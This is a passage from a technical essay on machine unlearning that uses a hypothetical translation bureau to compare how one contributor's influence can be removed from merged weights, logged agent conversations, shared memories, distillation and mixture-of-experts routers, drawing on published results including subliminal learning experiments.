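Dorna and colleagues also rounded the weights of their cleaned models to 4 bits and scored how well each measure's result held up, with 1 as the best score. Extraction strength scored 0.95 and word overlap 0.93, so the models' output text changed little. The probability of the correct answer scored 0.60, and membership inference based on the loss scored 0.48. Rounding can thus bring back a statistical trace of the removed data even when the model doesn't repeat it. Dorna and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a model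 passed a privacy test but failed it after rounding.

Rounding adds its own errors, so a changed score alone does not show residue. The tester should also round the reference model and compare the two rounded models. The test covers only the format the tester tried, and the bureau may later choose another.

### Comparing the weights

For a plain merge with fixed coefficients, only one list of weights is correct after separation. If Anna and Bruno can produce that list, they can confirm the separation by checking that the bureau's model matches it, without testing the model's behaviour.

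A difference in the weights proves much less. Reordering the units inside each layer, for example, changes the file but not the network's behaviour. The bureau could also leave the merged weights unchanged and add an adapter trained to suppress Carol's material. Ren and colleagues note that such an adapter cannot erase anything from the frozen weights, and whoever holds the files can switch it off.

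Nor does a difference from the reference prove that residue exists. Training with another random seed changes the weights by itself, as Tang and colleagues' retrained image networks showed. For methods that involve randomness, the formal definition of unlearning therefore compares probabilities over many possible runs. For every set R of possible weights, it requires

Pr(reference in R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(cleaned model in R) + δ

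and the same with the two models exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. Let R contain all the weights that would make the model produce a certain client's name, and suppose 2% of retrained models do this by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, at most about 2.2% of cleaned models may do so. Nobody can check this with one cleaned model and one reference, so in practice the guarantee has to come from a proof about the method.

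### When nobody can build the reference

If Anna's and Bruno's updates and data are gone, Carol can still use test material whose correct score she knows in advance. This could be the unused leaflets in a membership test, if they are comparable to the used ones, or facts that nobody else could have supplied. The base model never had her data, so it shows roughly how often a model guesses such facts by chance. It is a less reliable guide to general skill in medical translation, because Anna's or Bruno's work may have improved that skill.

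Carol can prepare a better test before the merge. She puts ten invented product codes into her leaflets and keeps a secret list of 99 similar, unused codes for each. After the removal, she checks which code in each group of 100 the model assigns the highest probability. If no residue remains, the real code should rank first in about one group in a hundred. The chance that it ranks first in two or more of the ten groups is then about 0.4%, so that result would be strong evidence of residue. Ren and colleagues describe a related proposal, in which owners add hidden watermarks to their data and look for them in the model's outputs after removal.

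Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. If 100 randomly chosen questions reveal no residue, Carol can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of questions of that kind would reveal any. She still doesn't know whether other kinds of question or further training would reveal some. Ren and colleagues write that there is no conclusive empirical way to verify removal from a large language model, and no theory that guarantees it for gradient ascent and similar methods. Without a reference or reliable records, she can say only that certain tests found no residue.

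### Replies in favour of approximate removal

Defenders of approximate methods can argue that some of the tests are too strict, because a probe or a few examples can also "recover" a class from a network that never trained on it, as Gao's and Ha's retrained networks show. This argument holds when the class is no easier to recover from the cleaned model than from the reference. It doesn't apply to SalUn on CIFAR-10, which scored far above the reference on both tests.

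A different reply is that even perfect removal does not control what a model produces. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records. A user enters that person's age and address, and the model infers a health condition from what it learned about similar people. A filter might prevent this, so the bureau may need one in addition to removal when a client mainly fears disclosure.

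Ren and colleagues argue that retraining a large model for every request is too expensive, and that suppression may be enough if the model no longer reproduces the material in the uses its owner expects. That might satisfy Carol as long as the bureau keeps the weights private and continues to test them. It would be a poor assurance if the bureau published the weights, because strangers could then train them further or round them. Bogen and colleagues expect suppression to fall short where a law explicitly requires removing training data, though it may be enough under rules that cover only a model's outputs.

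## Merged weights compared with separate models that exchange messages

Instead of merging weights, Anna, Bruno and Carol could have kept separate assistants that exchanged messages. Anna's assistant could have sent Carol's a question whenever a contract mentioned a drug. Whether this would be easier to undo than a merge depends on what the assistants do with the messages.

There are two main reasons to think that merging is inherently harder to reverse than exchanging messages. First, a merged weight doesn't show who contributed what. If a weight in the bureau's model is 0.555, no part of that number is labeled as Carol's, whereas a message from her assistant has a sender and a date. Second, Carol's corrections after a merge go into the joint weights along with everyone else's, and retrieval methods can at best return the assistant she had on the day of the merge. A separate assistant would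 have kept learning from her, and she could leave with it at any time.

A recorded linear merge allows one principal's contribution to be subtracted exactly, but training on messages usually leaves no record of how each sender changed the weights. If Bruno fine-tunes his assistant on Carol's messages, her influence spreads over millions of weights, and the sender's name on each message no longer helps to remove it.

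These arguments apply to different kinds of cooperation. The table compares five, assuming that the bureau kept good records.

| Arrangement | Work needed to remove Carol | Is removal exact? | What Carol takes | What Anna and Bruno keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed models exchanging logged messages | Replay conversations from her first message | Yes, if the replay is reproducible | Her assistant, unchanged | Their assistants, unchanged |
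| Models with editable memories | Delete her entries and rewrite everything derived from them | Yes, if every entry lists its sources | Her assistant and her own entries | Their assistants and the rebuilt memory |
| Models trained on each other's messages | Retrain every model that learned from hers | Only with retraining or a saved earlier version | Her assistant, with what it learned from the others | Retrained assistants |
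| Separately trained modules joined by a router | Delete her module and her part of the router | Yes, if nobody trained the parts jointly | Her module, which works with the public model | Their modules, unchanged |
| One merged set of weights | One subtraction, usually with rescaling | Yes, if nobody trained the merged weights afterwards | Only what she or the bureau saved | A merged model without her |

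### Fixed models and logged messages

If the assistants' weights never change, a message can affect an assistant only through the assistant's working state. This includes the conversation so far, any summaries and plans, and the key-value (KV) cache, which stores numbers that a transformer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and reuses to generate the next one. Clearing all this state removes Carol's influence from Bruno's assistant, but it also removes everyone else's, which matters if the assistant has been working on the same project for weeks.

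Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, show how to remove one contribution and keep the rest. They write the state after step t as

R(t) = F(R(t−1), o(t); θ)

where o(t) is the input at step t and θ is the fixed weights. If Carol's first message arrived at step τ, every state before τ is the same as it would have been without her. The bureau restores the state from step τ − 1 and runs the later steps again without her material. Reaching the present step T takes T − τ + 1 steps, and Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer if it can only read stored records or run the assistant forward.

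In a conversation of 100 steps, removing a message that arrived at step 81 means replaying 20 steps. Removing the contributions of a participant who joined at step 2 means replaying 99, which takes almost as much computation as starting again, though running a model usually takes much less computation than training one.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 280 conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each one, the model received a piece of private information and then used it in answers, summaries or plans. After the stored memory record was deleted, the model still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of conversations, depending on the test set, exactly as often as without the deletion. Replay reduced that rate to zero and recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart.

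The experimenters also tested for influence that never shows up as a quotable fact. The model had to choose between two similar providers after a user had ruled one of them out and then withdrawn that preference. A model that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the experimenters deleted the memory record, the model avoided the provider every time. When they removed the original text but left the model's own notes, it avoided the provider 80% of the time. It never mentioned the reason. After replay, the rate of avoidance returned to 32%.

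The proof assumes that all the other inputs would be the same without the removed material. If Bruno typed a question because of something Carol's assistant had told him, the replay still includes his question. The bureau would also have to replay all the assistants together, since a message from Anna's assistant may repeat something from Carol's.

### Sharing activations instead of text

Models can also exchange their internal numbers directly. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes text as a "lossy projection" of a model's internal state, because anything the model computed but did not write is lost to the next model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins one model's KV cache to another's at every layer, and the second model continues from the combined cache. According to *KVMARK* (2026), sharing caches has given consistently better accuracy than sharing text in mathematics,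 common-sense questions and programming, without extra training.

The weights stay fixed, so replay still works, but the records are much larger. For the Llama model above, a 16-bit cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so a 1,000-token message takes about 131 megabytes as a cache, compared with a few kilobytes as text. The bureau could store the text that Carol's assistant had read and recompute the cache from it, but that text might include leaflets she never meant to share.

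A cache may also disclose more than a written answer, and people can't check what it discloses by reading it. *KVMARK* describes a system called LCGuard that alters caches before transmission to make the sender's private inputs harder to reconstruct.

Deleting Carol's portion of Bruno's cache would not be enough to remove her information. Yao and colleagues deleted only the cache entries for the private information itself, and in one test set the model still revealed that information in 93% of conversations, because it had computed later entries using the deleted ones. On average, the model's actions were also further from those of a clean model than when nothing was deleted.

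Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that different models generally need a trained converter. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) proposes one for models from different families. If the bureau trained a converter on Carol's work, the converter's weights would contain her influence even though the assistants' weights did not.

### Editable memories

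Many assistants store notes outside their weights and look them up later. Suppose the three assistants share such a memory. Carol's assistant adds a note about a client's preferred terms, a monthly summary combines it with notes from the other two, and Bruno's assistant turns the summary into a checklist. Deleting Carol's note leaves the summary and the checklist in place.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of residue in such systems. Content residue is still readable, as when the summary names Carol's client. Behavioural residue affects decisions, and derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the deleted material from summaries or other products. The survey cites an audit of a memory that stored both raw entries and summaries of key facts. After only the raw entries were deleted, the memory layer with the most residue scored 0.20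 with a Gemma model and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini.

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 50 long dialogues, with 135 requests to forget something and 1,742 questions. Each dialogue also has a version without the requests, so a memory system gets no credit for forgetting something it never stored. They tested six widely used memory systems with three language models and describe the results as negative.

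Exact deletion is still possible if every entry lists its sources. The bureau deletes Carol's notes, writes a new summary from Anna's and Bruno's, and then writes a new checklist from that summary. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes a procedure for such repairs, in which some replacements have to wait for others. Deleting Carol's sentences from the old summary isn't enough, because her notes may have affected which of Anna's notes the summary included. TIES-Merging has a similar problem, since one person's update can determine which entries in the others' updates are kept.

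According to the survey, experiments with several agents have not shown that removal is complete when the agents have different owners, or when a disconnected copy later rejoins. For example, if Bruno's laptop is offline when Carol's notes are deleted, it could restore them the next time it synchronises.

An assistant may also have more than one way to find the same fact. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes agents that can answer from their weights, their memory or a web search. If Bruno's assistant can still name Carol's client after the deletion, the bureau should repeat the question with the memory and web search switched off. If the assistant still names the client, the fact is in its weights.

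### Training on each other's messages

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from soft labels, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which several models produce joint answers, for example by debating or by averaging their probabilities. Each model then trains on those answers, and the process repeats. With groups of three language models and up to three rounds, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average over 15 tasks, and the joint system improved by 14.9%.

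After one round, every model has learned from answers that all the others helped to produce. If Carol leaves after three rounds, removing her assistant's contribution exactly requires resetting Anna's and Bruno's assistants to their starting weights and repeating all three rounds without hers. Carol's assistant has also learned from theirs, so Anna and Bruno may ask her to retrain it before she takes it with her.

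Bruno could partly fill in the missing record by saving his weights before and after training on Carol's messages. The difference would show what that training changed. If he has trained on nothing else since, he can go back to the weights he saved before that training. But people usually mix messages from several senders in one training run, and any later training depends on the weights it started from, so subtracting the difference would no longer remove Carol's contribution exactly.

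Dividing the training in advance can reduce the amount of retraining. SISA trains separate models on separate portions of the data. A deletion affects only one model because, as *Machine Unlearning* (2019) explains, no information flows between them. Quan, Li and Montana (2025) point out in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* that ordinary distillation destroys this advantage. If four teacher models jointly label all the data for two student models, deleting data from one teacher's training set changes the labels for both students, and both have to be retrained from scratch.

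Quan and colleagues propose PURGE, which assigns each teacher to only one student. Suppose teachers 1 and 2 label data for student A, and teachers 3 and 4 label data for student B. Teacher 1 labels the first half of A's data alone, then teachers 1 and 2 label the second half together. If teacher 2 has to forget something, student A goes back to the version saved at the halfway point and trains on new labels from there. Student B is unaffected. The same procedure would work if teacher 2 left altogether. On several datasets, the students were about as accurate as with standard methods.

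Retraining may sometimes remove more than necessary. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that soft labels carried only limited exploitable information from one portion of the data to another. That might satisfy someone who mainly fears disclosure, but the student may still differ from the retrained reference. Research on subliminal learning also shows that outputs can transmit more than a reader would notice.

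### Influence through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from teacher to student through data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a similar design:

1. They tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
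2. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the teacher's instruction.
4. They put 50 questions about its preferences to the student, 100 times each, and count how often it names the animal.

Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named a wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it named one up to 50.4% of the time with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model). When the prompt in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

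The effect depends heavily on the settings. Under the default prompt, the figure was 20.8% with a LoRA adapter of rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. The student that reached 50.4% scored only 12.9% with an empty prompt. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1 and concluded that the effect is a fragile artefact of LoRA.

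Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning does not require LoRA. A trait also passed between copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

They then tested whether the teacher and student have to share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that they do, because the student can decode the pattern only if its internal structure is like the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained students under many settings and compared them with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student named the target animal with a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students, in percentage points:

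| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

All five effects were statistically significant, so transfer doesn't require a common starting point, but it is much stronger with one. The translators' models share a starting point, because otherwise the translators could not have merged them by adding task vectors. If the models trained on each other's messages instead, they would be in the situation where hidden influence is strongest.

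Checking the messages for names and medical terms would not rule this out. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, although the order of the numbers no longer meant anything. They also tried a version in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This version needed less training and gave more consistent transfer.

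The bureau may be able to find and remove the signal before training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing a single direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would write different things. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect. But both methods require the bureau to know which trait to look for, and no single word like "wolf" describes Carol's influence.

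These experiments mostly concern simple preferences such as favourite animals. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general ability. The experiments do not show that an unpublished dosage table could pass through a list of numbers. Bruno's assistant might more plausibly pick up some of Carol's style or choice of terms if he trained it on her assistant's messages about invoices.

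### Separately trained modules joined by a router

The Allen Institute for AI designed FlexOlmo, a language model, so that contributors can leave. It is a mixture of experts: each layer contains several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (*FLEXOLMO*, 2025) start with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that becomes an expert, and trains the copy on private data alongside the original. The public model's own weights stay fixed, so all the new experts are trained to work with the same original networks.

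The router has one vector for each expert. An owner's vector starts as the average of their documents' embeddings, and the owner then trains it together with the expert. For each token, the router scores every expert by taking the dot product of the expert's vector and the token's vector, then chooses the experts with the highest scores.

Suppose a token's numbers are (0.6, 0.8), and the router chooses two experts:

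| Expert | Row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 |
| Anna's | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.62 |
| Carol's | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.84 |

The router chooses Carol's expert and the public one. If Carol leaves, the bureau deletes her expert and her row, and the router chooses the public expert and Anna's. This is exactly what would have happened if Carol had never joined, because no other number depended on her data. (The real router also adds a fixed handicap to each private expert's score.)

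Shi and colleagues trained experts on seven collections of data, including news, computer code and Reddit posts. These are average scores over ten groups of tests and a set of programming tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 |
| Best competing method, which averages the outputs of two chosen models | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo without joint tuning of the router | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo with joint tuning | 52.4 |

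When they removed the news expert, the score for writing news fell, while scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

Complete removal is strictly guaranteed only for the version that scored 51.3. In the other version, each owner picks out public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developers then tune all the router's rows on the combined selection. Anna's row therefore depends slightly on Carol's selection, and deleting Carol's row does not undo that. The bureau would have to repeat the tuning without Carol's selection or skip the tuning altogether. Shi and colleagues' model scored 1.1 points lower without it.

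Carol can take her expert and run it with the public model, so she keeps a working assistant, but the others may still have copies of the expert. To test how much private text someone could extract, Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the documents, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematical data. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that contributors to FlexOlmo also disclose the average summary of their private documents through the router, and proposes mixing that summary with public data first.

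#### Shared layers in BAR

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a system that gives up part of this separation. The system is meant to add skills such as using software tools to a finished chatbot. FlexOlmo's method of keeping all the shared layers fixed did not work for this. An expert in tool use scored 20.3 with those layers fixed and 46.4 when its training could also change the layers that read and write tokens.

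Their system, BAR, therefore lets each expert's training change some shared layers and averages the resulting versions afterwards. Deleting Carol's expert from such a model would leave her part of the average behind. If the bureau had saved everyone's version of the shared layers, it could still remove her part exactly by averaging the remaining versions again and then retraining the router without her examples. Retraining the router is much less work than retraining the experts because it uses only 5% of the examples from one stage of the experts' training.

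Morrison and colleagues added their experts one at a time, so the model before the last addition shows roughly what removing that expert would do:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety expert | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 46.5 |
| With the safety expert | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |

The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and chat, which changed by less than two points.

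Ordinary weight averaging was a poor alternative in this experiment. When the separate models had been extensively trained further on their own subjects, the averaged model scored 6.5 overall, compared with 31.3 for the model they started from. Without that training stage, it scored 36.9. For updates as large as those from the extensive training, a router may be the only practical choice, regardless of the translators' views on leaving.

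Keeping the experts separate makes the model larger. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters in total and uses 20 billion for each token, while a merge of 7-billion-parameter models still has 7 billion. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces the size by using small low-rank adapters as experts, attached to the public expert.

### Is merging inherently harder to undo?

With good records, subtracting Carol's update from a merged model that hasn't been changed since takes less work than replaying a year of conversations, and much less than retraining two assistants that learned from hers.

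If nobody planned for a departure, a contribution is harder to remove from merged weights. Fixed models and separate modules stay apart by default, so even a bureau with no records can disconnect Carol's. A merge combines the updates immediately, and removing one exactly then requires a file that somebody must have saved. Training on messages makes removal at least as hard, and it is easier to do by accident, because a bureau may reuse its old conversations as training data without regarding this as a merge.

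A more serious objection is that Carol has no separate model that keeps learning for her, but the translators could avoid this by continuing to train their own assistants and making a new merge from them every month. Carol could then leave with an up-to-date assistant, and the next merge would omit her update. The translators would have to send each correction to one person's assistant instead of training the merged model on it, and store and train three models as well as the merged one.

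None of the five arrangements can take back a fact someone has already learned. If Carol's assistant has told Bruno about an unpublished dosage, he may remember it after the bureau has deleted every trace of it from its systems, and a client may already have received a translation that contains it. Yao and colleagues exclude such outside effects from their guarantee. Carol can control such disclosure only beforehand, by limiting what her assistant may send and what she includes in the training data for any update she shares.
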